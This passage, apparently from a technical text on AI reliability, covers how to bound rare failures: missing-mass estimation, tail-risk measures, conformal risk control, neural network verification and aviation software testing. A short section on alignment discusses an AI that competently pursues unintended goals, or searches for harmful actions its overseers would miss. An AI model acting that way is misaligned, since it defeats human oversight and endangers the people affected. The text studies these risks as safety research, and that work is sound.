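The same count works for failures. Suppose a developer tests the assistant that gets 390 rare questions wrong on 10,000 fresh requests. On average, it fails about 97 times on 86 different questions, 76 of which it gets wrong exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate for the total probability of wrong answers the test did not reveal is then 76/10,000, or 0.76%, which is about the true figure. If the developer corrects the answers to all 86 questions, they have good reason to think that most of the original 1% failure rate remains. The rule of three could not have shown this, because the developer has changed the assistant in response to the test.

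*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimator also closely tracked the true missing mass in two simulations with 100 possible outcomes. In one simulation all outcomes were equally likely, and in the other each was 5% less likely than the one before.

After a clean test, however, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If the true failure probability is one in a million, the absolute error is only a millionth, which is excellent, but the relative error is 100%. Over 100 million requests, the error amounts to 100 failures.

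Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no other estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. Their theorem gives a fixed error level and an infinite sequence of increasing sample sizes. For every estimator, some distribution makes the relative error exceed that level at all of those sample sizes, with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the samples grow. Collecting more data therefore does not always make the estimate as accurate as the developer would like.

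The proof is another version of the two-model argument. It uses a distribution whose outcomes come in pairs, with each pair half as likely as the one before. Within a pair, one outcome has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters. Two such distributions that divide one pair in opposite ways can both produce a sample that contains every outcome up to the first member of that pair and nothing beyond it. The missing mass is then 1.4 times as large for one distribution as for the other. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be off by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

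This coincidence is uncommon, but its probability stays above 2 in 10,000 however large the sample becomes. The error level in the theorem is also only 0.0001, and Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious attempt to improve it. Their result rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that estimates of missing mass are usually poor.

An estimator can do better with assumptions about the distribution. Good–Turing has a small relative error in large samples if the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once grows without limit as the sample grows. This happens when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning many kinds at every level of rarity, as language often does. An estimator can also assume a simple formula for the probabilities and fit its parameters to the common outcomes. A clean test offers little support for either assumption about failures, since it contains no failures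 to show how they are distributed.

Mossel and Ohannessian extend the theorem to continuous quantities. Without assumptions about the tail, no estimator can reliably achieve relative accuracy for the probability that the next value will exceed the largest so far. If the values are losses, a developer cannot reliably estimate from the test results alone how likely the next request is to cause more harm than any request in the test.

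### A limit on the unseen is not knowledge of it

Setting an upper limit on the missing mass is easier than estimating it with small relative error. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2026) reviews an older upper bound on the missing mass, equal to its expected value plus √(ln(1/δ)/n). For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term is about 0.017, or 170 times 1/n. Mourtada's own bound replaces that term with a constant times ln(1/δ)/n, which shrinks much faster as the sample grows.

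Mourtada also shows that this rate is usually the best possible, because a sample of size n can miss an entire group of kinds. If the group has total probability q, this happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The exception is a distribution with a gap in its probabilities, where no group of kinds has a total probability of roughly the right size. The new bound is a theoretical advance, but its constants are very large. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the ln(1/δ)/n term alone exceeds 3, so the bound is vacuous. Both bounds also include an expected missing mass, which the developer would have to estimate.

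Even a tight bound on the missing mass would limit only how often unseen kinds of request arise. Suppose a developer could show that 2% of requests will be on topics missing from the training data. The assistant might answer all of them well or fail on every one, so the bound allows up to two million such failures in 100 million requests. A separate test of 10,000 requests with no failures lowers that figure to 30,000, but this calculation relies on checking the assistant's answers and does not use the missing mass. Mourtada notes that, for any single topic absent from the sample, one can infer only that its probability is at most of the order of 1/n.

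The missing mass also depends on how the developer sorts requests into kinds. If every different wording counts as its own kind, almost every request appears exactly once in the sample, and the Good–Turing estimate is close to 100%. If the developer uses 50 broad topics, all of them will probably appear several times, and the estimate will be zero. The topic "medication" would then count as seen, even if the sample did not include the one dosage question that the assistant gets fatally wrong.

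## Guarantees about the worst fraction of cases

An average can hide a few terrible outcomes among many good ones. One response is to exclude the good outcomes and bound the losses of the rest.

A quantile marks where the worst outcomes begin. For example, the 80th percentile is the smallest value that at least 80% of losses do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Here, the worst 10% of cases corresponds to α = 0.1, though many papers call this "level 0.9".

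Suppose ten requests have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The average is 2. The 80th percentile is also 2, because eight of the ten losses are 2 or less. CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the worst fifth, 6 and 10, which is 8. At α = 0.1 it is 10, the largest loss, and at α = 1 it is the average of all ten. If the 10 became 10,000, the 80th percentile would still be 2, but CVaR at α = 0.2 would rise to 5,003. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR because a quantile ignores how bad the losses beyond it are.

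In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that gives CVaR without first sorting the losses:

CVaR = minimum over μ of [ μ + average of max(loss − μ, 0) / α ]

Here μ is a threshold, and the average runs over all cases. The mean of the worst fraction equals μ plus the mean amount by which those losses exceed μ. The formula counts losses below μ as zero excess and also includes any excess from cases outside the worst fraction, so a badly chosen threshold can only make the result too high. In the example, μ = 2 leaves excesses of 4 and 8, which average 1.2 over the ten requests. Dividing by 0.2 gives 6, and adding μ gives 8. With μ = 0, the result would be 10.

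CVaR is also the highest average loss that a change in the mix of inputs could cause if no input became more than 1/α times as common. A bound on the worst 5% therefore still limits the average loss at the hospital where medication requests rise from 1% to 20% of the total. It also limits the average loss in any group that makes up at least 5% of requests, including groups the developer never thought to define. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses CVaR as a measure of fairness for this reason.

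### What a bound on the average says about the tail

Setting μ = 0 in the formula shows that, for losses that are never negative,

CVaR at α ≤ expected risk / α

The two sides are equal when all the loss falls within the worst fraction. The assistant's clean test gave an upper bound of 0.0003 on its expected risk, so its average loss is at most 0.03 in the worst 1% of cases and 0.3 in the worst 0.1%. For the worst 0.01%, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

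Converting a bound on the average loss into a bound on a high quantile also gives loose results for more common losses. Snell and colleagues tested this on a network that lists the objects in photographs, with a loss between 0 and 1. The conversion, by Markov's inequality, gave a bound of 0.968 on the quantile, compared with 0.166 for a bound computed directly from the sorted losses.

### Certifying a quantile from sorted losses

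The chance that 59 independent losses all fall below the 95th percentile is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. So with 95% confidence, the largest of 59 losses is at least the 95th percentile. If all 59 are zero, the tester has certified that the 95th percentile is zero. A tester who wants to use the second-largest loss instead needs 93 samples.

This applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to a graded loss. The loss needs no ceiling, because a quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. With 10,000 tests, the largest loss bounds the 99.97th percentile from above, and roughly the 84th largest bounds the 99th. Bounding the loss that only one request in a million exceeds takes about three million tests.

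### Certifying the average loss in the tail

A bound on CVaR has to account for losses larger than any in the sample. Snell and colleagues first compute, for each observed loss, a lower limit on the share of all losses at or below it. They then assume the worst case that these limits allow, in which every loss above the largest observed one takes the maximum possible value.

A simplified version uses only the largest observed loss. Suppose graders score the assistant's answers from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as possible), and the 10,000 test losses average 0.05 and never exceed 0.2. Hoeffding's bound limits the expected risk to about 0.062. The largest test loss shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.03% of requests have a loss above 0.2, and none can exceed 0.2 by more than 0.8. Putting μ = 0.2 into the formula gives

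CVaR at α ≤ 0.2 + 0.0003 × 0.8 / α

| Worst fraction of requests | Limit from dividing the bound on the average | Limit from the largest test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 1% | None below 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | None below 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.01% | None below 1 | None below 1 |

The direct calculation is far better for the worst 1% and 0.1%, but it still depends on B, the largest possible loss. After a clean test, it gives a limit of about 3B/(αn), which is the earlier bound on expected harm, 3B/n, divided by α. If one answer could cause a loss of a million, the limit for the worst 1% would be about 30,000.

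### A bound for models trained on the same data

These calculations assume a fixed model. For a model that training has chosen, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved a PAC-Bayes version. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every posterior Q satisfies

CVaR ≤ Ĉ + √( 27ĈK / (5αn) ) + 2εĈ + 27K / (5αn)

The left side is the true CVaR, averaged over models drawn from Q. On the right, Ĉ is the CVaR of the training losses, each averaged over the same models. The complexity term K is KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ), where N is log₂(n/α) rounded up. The correction ε is √( ln(N/δ)/(2αn) ) + ln(N/δ)/(3αn).

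Apart from its small effect on N, the sample size appears only as αn, the average number of samples in the worst fraction. This is because the proof rewrites CVaR as an ordinary average in which each loss has a weight of up to 1/α, then applies the usual tools for averages to the weighted losses. Heavier weights increase chance fluctuations. If the largest possible loss is B, rescaling turns the last term into 27BK/(5αn).

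In the most favourable case, both Ĉ and KL(Q‖P) are zero. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.035 for the worst 10% of cases, 0.36 for the worst 1%, and a vacuous 3.7 for the worst 0.1%. The earlier model with a 1,000-bit description would need about 380,000 training examples, and no errors on any of them, to get a bound of 0.1 on its worst 10%.

Mhammedi and colleagues also cover unbounded losses, but they assume that the chance of a large loss shrinks at least exponentially, at a known rate, as the loss grows. That assumption already includes most of what a developer worried about catastrophes needs to prove.

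### Adjusting a system until it meets a target

Many systems have a setting that trades usefulness for caution, such as the toxicity score above which a filter blocks an answer. Conformal risk control uses a calibration sample, a set of inputs with known losses, to choose that setting. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which the developer adds one imaginary input with the largest possible loss, B, to the n real ones, then picks the least cautious setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses meets the target.

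The expected loss on the next input is then at most the target. The proof relies on symmetry, because the next input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and setting its unknown loss to B can only make the choice more cautious. The guarantee averages over possible calibration samples, so it provides no confidence level for the developer's particular sample.

The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss on any input. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with correcting only the average loss curve, which is less pessimistic but has a guarantee only in the limit of large samples.

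Conformal risk control in this form limits an average. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies it to language models, with a target for average loss on a safety measure. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to CVaR by running it on the transformed loss inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a threshold μ chosen using separate data. The imaginary input can then add as much as B/(α(n + 1)) to the average. With 10,000 calibration inputs and a largest loss of 1, the developer can't set a target below about 0.01 for the worst 1% of cases. For the worst 0.01%, the lowest possible target is about 1, which is the largest loss.

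### Tail guarantees for language models

Snell and colleagues' quantile risk control bounds quantiles and tail averages at a stated confidence level. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applied it to language models by selecting the candidate prompts that keep a chosen risk measure below a threshold.

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues controlled the toxicity of answers from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They drew 10,000 prompts from a public collection and generated 40 answers to each. To save money, they used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters. A deliberately biased version of that classifier served as the automatic scorer, which blocked answers it scored above a threshold. The loss was the original classifier's highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1, among the answers that passed. If none passed, the model declined to answer and the loss was zero.

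The researchers used 6,000 prompts to set the threshold and 4,000 to test it. They aimed for a CVaR between 0.15 and 0.35 over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of prompts, at 95% confidence. All three methods met the targets. The researchers' own method, which estimates CVaR from the sorted losses and adds a margin based on the normal distribution, generated the fewest answers before one passed. Even the smallest tail, the worst 10%, contained about 600 of the 6,000 prompts used to set the threshold.

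That normal-distribution margin is reliable only for large samples. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 method with 200 calibration examples on three tasks. In one, BERT, an older language model, listed the emotions in Reddit comments, and the loss was the share of true emotions it missed. The goal was an average loss of at most 0.4 in the worst fifth of comments, with 90% confidence. The method met that target in only 84% of 1,000 repetitions.

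Shi and colleagues propose an alternative with a finite-sample guarantee. The sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals, and every way of distributing a batch of future losses among them is equally likely. The method assigns each future loss the highest value in its interval and chooses a setting that meets the target in 90% of these distributions. It met the target in 92.5% of repetitions and listed an average of 5.4 of the 28 possible emotions. A method from Snell and colleagues met the target every time but listed an average of 11.1. The highest interval extends to the largest possible loss, so Shi and colleagues' method also depends on that maximum.

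All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the calibration sample. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption by adjusting the filter after every request. The filter becomes stricter when recent losses push the tail average above the target and looser when they do not. In a test with Llama 3.2-3B, the target was an average toxicity of 0.1 over the worst 15% of cases. The average stayed close to that target even when the researchers made the answers progressively more toxic.

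The guarantee covers past losses, up to an error term that shrinks as the number of requests grows. It does not prevent any particular loss, and the developer must learn the true loss after each answer to make the next adjustment. For the worst 15%, the main error term in the proof is still about 0.14 after 10,000 requests, which is more than the target. For the worst 0.01%, the same term would be about 2,500 after 100 million requests, although the loss can't exceed 1.

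### Training on the tail

A developer can also train a model to do better on its worst cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RA-RLHF, which adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve the model's lowest-scoring outputs instead of its average. In *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) present this kind of objective as a compromise between training on the average and training on the single worst case, which can sacrifice too much average performance.

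Such training may reduce CVaR, but as Yeh and colleagues note, it gives no guarantee. For example, the assistant that learned the correct answer to every question in its 10,000 training requests has zero loss on all of them, so its training CVaR is zero for every α. But it answers about 390 rare questions wrongly, and these make up almost 1% of requests, so its true CVaR over the worst 1% is about 0.98. Certifying a model requires either fresh data or a bound that accounts for training. Yeh and colleagues combine risk reduction with certification by including the calibration step in training, so that the model learns to perform well under the risk limit that calibration will later impose.

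### How small the worst fraction can be

When serious failures are common enough to appear in tests, a tail measure can change which model a developer should prefer. Suppose one version of the assistant has a loss of 0.1 on 10% of requests, another has a loss of 1 on 0.5%, and both have zero loss on the rest. The second has the lower average loss, 0.005 against 0.01. But over the worst 1% of requests, its average loss is 0.5, against 0.1 for the first. Ten thousand tests would show about 50 of the second version's serious failures, enough to make the difference clear.

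The scattered, concentrated and catastrophic models are harder to tell apart. Each has an expected risk of 0.001, and all of its loss falls within the worst 1% of requests, so each has a CVaR of 0.1 at that level. The catastrophic model has a higher CVaR than the other two only when α is below 0.001. At 0.0001, its CVaR is 10 and theirs is 1. But a test of 10,000 requests with no errors gives no useful bound on the tail average unless α is well above 0.0003. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) likewise describes conformal guarantees as holding at the scale of the calibration sample, and predictions at deployment scale as needing assumptions about the shape of the tail.

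At deployment scale, even a small fraction of cases includes many requests. The worst 1% of 100 million requests is a million. If 100 of those led to a death, each scored as a loss of 1, the deaths would add only 0.0001 to the group's average loss.

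## Guarantees that cover every input

If a single failure is unacceptable, no fraction of cases is small enough to ignore. Worst-case risk is the largest loss on any input in a stated set. When the set contains every input that can occur in use,

expected risk ≤ CVaR at α ≤ worst-case risk

for every α. In the earlier example of ten requests, the average loss is 2, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 8 and worst-case risk is 10. An upper limit on worst-case risk therefore limits the other two measures as well, but the reverse is not true.

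Suppose the assistant fails, with a loss of 1, on exactly one request, which makes up a fraction p of all requests. Its expected risk is p, and its CVaR is p/α if p is below α. Both shrink towards zero as the request becomes rarer, while worst-case risk stays at 1, the highest possible value. If p is one in a trillion, the failure is unlikely to show up in the test or in ordinary use, but someone deliberately searching for the request might still find it.

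Testing every possible request would provide a guarantee, but there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs must, in the worst case, test a number of inputs proportional to the total. This follows from the earlier argument about two models with the same test results.

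A claim about every input therefore needs information that test results do not contain. This information can come from an assumption about how the output varies between tested points, from the network's parameters, or from random noise that the developer adds.

### Extending a test to its neighbourhood

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. If the constant is 5, moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most five times that distance.

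Suppose a small controller reads one sensor, scaled from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most five times any change in the reading. An output above 0.7 counts as a failure. A test at a reading of 0.5 gives an output of 0.2. To fail, the output would have to rise by more than 0.5, which takes a change in the reading of more than 0.1. This test rules out failure at every reading from 0.4 to 0.6. If tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same margin, the five tests together cover the whole range.

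The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of sensors. If distance means the largest change in any one reading, each test covers a square with sides of 0.2 for two sensors and a cube with sides of the same length for three. Covering all combinations of d readings takes 5ᵈ tests.

| Number of inputs | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | About 10 million |
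| 3,072 (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) | About 10²¹⁴⁷ |

Gauffriau and colleagues, whose network must never underestimate, assumed instead that the true quantity never falls when an input rises, as a vehicle's braking distance never falls when its speed or mass increases. The braking distance at the highest speed and mass in a box of possible values is then an upper limit for the whole box. Their network has no negative weights, so its output can't fall when an input rises either. If its output at the lowest corner of the box is at least the true distance at the highest corner, it never underestimates anywhere in the box. A finite number of boxes can cover the whole domain, but with an evenly spaced grid this number again grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their adaptive method uses fewer boxes where the quantity changes slowly, though its worst case is no better.

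These guarantees hold only if the assumed Lipschitz constant is valid. Test results can't establish that, because a narrow spike between two tested points would not show up. For a neural network, a developer can compute a valid constant by multiplying limits for the successive layers, but any overestimates multiply too. If the limit for each of ten layers is twice as high as necessary, the product can be about 1,000 times too high, and the certified neighbourhood about 1,000 times too narrow.

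*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* raises two further problems for language models. The constants concern distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, not differences between texts. Forcing the constants down also stops a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, from concentrating sharply on particular tokens, as some tasks require.

### Following a range of inputs through a network

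Verification programs use the network's parameters more directly. In the simplest method, interval bound propagation, the verifier starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = h₁ + h₂

Replacing negative values with zero, as both neurons do, is a common operation called ReLU. The calculation has three steps:

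1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. So does the difference x₁ − x₂, whose lowest value combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂.
2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This proves that none of the infinitely many inputs gives an output above 4. The true maximum is 2. The intervals overestimate it because they do not record that both neurons depend on the same x₂, which must be 1 for h₁ to reach 2 and −1 for h₂ to reach 2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a similar example without ReLU, where intervals also double the true range. The excess can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some tighter intermediate bounds with intervals in networks that classify handwritten digits, the final bounds moved by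 less than 6 for a four-layer network and by at least 750 for a six-layer one.

Suppose an output above 3 counts as a failure. No input causes one, but the interval calculation can't prove this. The verifier can split the range of x₂ in two. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1, so the output is at most 3. The other half gives the same limit by symmetry, which completes the proof. Splitting x₂ into four ranges lowers the limit to 2.5. This strategy is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every piece safe, found a counterexample or run out of time.

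We can also bound each neuron with a straight line instead of two fixed numbers. For any y between −2 and 2, max(0, y) is at most y/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons and adding the results gives x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels out. The output is therefore at most 3, and we get this bound without splitting. CROWN, a widely used family of verification methods, relies on this idea.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Memory also limits verifiers. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, a network's weights took up about 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes of the bounding lines took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

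### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property, and the verifier must either prove the property for the whole set or find a counterexample within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

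| Network | Parameters | Inputs that each problem covers | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| Control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits, in two to six dimensions | 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 12 problems |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image, in anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
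| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 of the full scale in each colour value of one image | 123 proofs in 200 problems |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the numerical codes of one sentence's variations | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples in 1,080 problems |

Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. A problem's difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its problems change only one pixel, while the transformer problems exclude images that a simple method could already verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers gave it ten penalties for answers to other problems.

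The sentence classifiers are the most similar to the assistant. They sort queries in two areas, medical safety and whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, and the verifier then examines a box that contains the vectors of several rewordings. Many points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample may not be a request that someone could type. The guarantee does not cover rewordings whose vectors fall outside the box.

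Even networks trained to be easy to verify lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% of them would still be classified correctly under every change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second without any such error. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that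 a result very close to a property's boundary can depend on this rounding.

Research on language models is at a smaller scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops proofs for BERT-tiny and GPT-2, both far smaller than today's leading models. The proofs show that a finding about how a model processes one input also holds in a limited neighbourhood around that input.

### Certificates from added noise

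Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks because it doesn't track values through the layers. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and takes the most common class as the answer. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change the share of copies assigned to each class.

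A theorem that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 makes this exact. If p₁ is the probability of the most common class under noise and p₂ that of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. In an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a change of size 3 could switch nine values from 0 to 1 or shift every value by about 0.008.

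Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, combined a classifier of 87 million parameters with a noise-removing model of 552 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 74% of test images against changes of size 0.5, 64% at size 1 and 29% at size 3. The method's main drawback is the number of noisy copies it needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster and raises certified accuracy above that of standard smoothing.

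Sampling can support a claim about every small change because the developer chose the noise and knows its distribution exactly. The claim still has a confidence level, and Hedayatnia and colleagues, who used 10,000 noisy copies per image, allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same class, the clean-test formula leaves a probability of up to 0.0007 for other classes, so the largest change that can be certified is about 3.2σ.

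### Certificates around test points

Most of these results concern the neighbourhood of a particular input. In their paper on adversarial risk, Uesato and colleagues distinguish this kind of certificate from one for the whole model. They define adversarial risk as the largest loss within a small distance of each input, averaged over the input distribution. Adversarial risk is at least as high as expected risk and at most as high as worst-case risk.

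Adversarial risk is still an average, so a test of it has the same limits as any other test. The ImageNet results, for example, come from only 100 images. Suppose a developer could prove that the assistant correctly answers all 10,000 test requests and every close variation of them. By the rule of three, up to 30,000 of the 100 million requests in use could still fail or have a close variation that fails.

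The developer could instead certify each new request as it arrives, but a robustness certificate would then show only that similar requests get the same answer. For a new question about a drug dose, that answer could be fatally wrong, and the developer has no verified answer to compare it with, as researchers do for their test images. Searching for a failure near each request proves even less, since the search could miss one.

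The control-system problems in the competition cover every state within fixed limits. This is possible because they have at most six dimensions and a formula that defines failure for every state, whereas an open-ended assistant has neither so few dimensions nor such a formula.

### The case for aiming at the worst case

Some alignment researchers argue that worst-case guarantees are still necessary. One severe failure by a powerful AI system could cause irreversible damage before anyone can step in, so good average performance on the training distribution is not enough.

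The argument does not require a system to answer every request correctly, which would be hopeless. A system, like a person, may perform poorly in an unfamiliar situation because it lacks the ability to handle it. The greater danger is a system that still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. A guarantee that excluded only this behaviour would be valuable and might be easier to achieve.

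The two main obstacles are that complex networks are very hard to verify and that nobody knows how to define catastrophe formally. Developers could reduce the first difficulty by training models to be easy to verify and by choosing properties that the models satisfy by a wide margin. As the definition, they could use a model of a trusted overseer who judges whether an output is catastrophic. This model wouldn't have to be fast enough for everyday use, because only the verifier would need it.

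A critic can reply that verification might query the overseer model far more often than training would, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Defenders answer that the amount depends on the property being verified. Avoiding catastrophe may take only a little of a model's capacity even when its main task takes almost all of it, so verification might add relatively little computation.

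Inspecting the inside of the network might also reveal such failures. Pursuing the wrong goal competently takes skill, and training develops skill only in parts of the network that are active on training inputs. Those parts should therefore be visible during ordinary operation, even if the situation that would make them dangerous has never occurred. This is a reason to look for them, but it does not guarantee that anyone would recognise the danger.

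### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that extends verification from a network's outputs to their effects. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

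For the assistant, the specification could be that its advice never leads a patient to take more than the safe daily dose of a medicine. The world model would have to describe how patients act on advice and what other medicines they take. A proof would cover every request, including those too rare to appear in any test.

The main objection is that a proof covers only what the formal description contains. If the table of safe doses has a misprint, or a patient misreads the units in a way that the world model leaves out, the patient could die even though the proof correctly shows that worst-case risk in the model is zero.

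Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are difficult to define in general, but they point out that theoretical definitions exist and that harm could be defined separately for each use. Developers who doubt any single specification could require the system to satisfy several, or use a probability distribution over specifications. They say the world model should, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur. For example, it could include patients who misread units. The proof then holds in reality as long as the actual situation is among those possibilities.

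They also argue that testing depends on strong assumptions, especially that inputs in use will resemble those in the test. Powerful AI is likely to create new situations, so they expect this assumption to fail. They cite bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

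Including extra possibilities has the same drawback as the intervals in the two-neuron network: the verifier can prove fewer true properties as the range widens. If the world model includes patients who take a hundred times the recommended dose, no assistant that gives dosage advice could pass. The proof also can't show that reality lies within the model. People have to check that by observation, which is difficult because the rarest human behaviour is as hard to observe as the rarest failure of a network.

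### Worst-case assumptions as a convenience

Cryptographers design systems as though an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening. They do this because the assumption is simple and a method that works under it also works in easier conditions. A researcher can study the worst possible request to the assistant for the same reasons, without thinking that anyone is likely to send it.

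Assuming the worst case is realistic when someone is searching for failures, such as a person who wants to misuse the assistant, or when a capable AI system is looking for harmful actions its overseers would miss. In other situations, this assumption can make a problem impossible to solve, because no learning algorithm can do well under every possible relationship between inputs and correct answers. A developer can then assume the worst about one part of the problem, such as how users word their requests, and rely on statistical assumptions for the rest.

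## What failure-free service of software and vehicles has shown

Aviation engineers encountered these limits long before anyone tested a language model. Aircraft software is usually too complex to verify for every input, so engineers would like to rely on the number of hours it has run without failure in testing or service.

An often-quoted target for a critical aircraft system is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The target is this strict because aircraft fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall chance.

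### How long a test would take

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails with probability one in a billion on each ten-hour mission, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is this low would take about 30 billion hours of operation without a failure.

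The wait is so long partly because flight-control computers work fast. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the target allows one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. If a system received only one input a month in use, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 16 days. The assistant's developer can also test faster than users send requests, by running many tests at once, but someone still has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes much longer than producing it.

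### Why debugging does not rescue the estimate

Testers normally repair faults as they find them, so the software should improve during the test. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses the curve to predict the failure rate of the latest version without a new test of that version.

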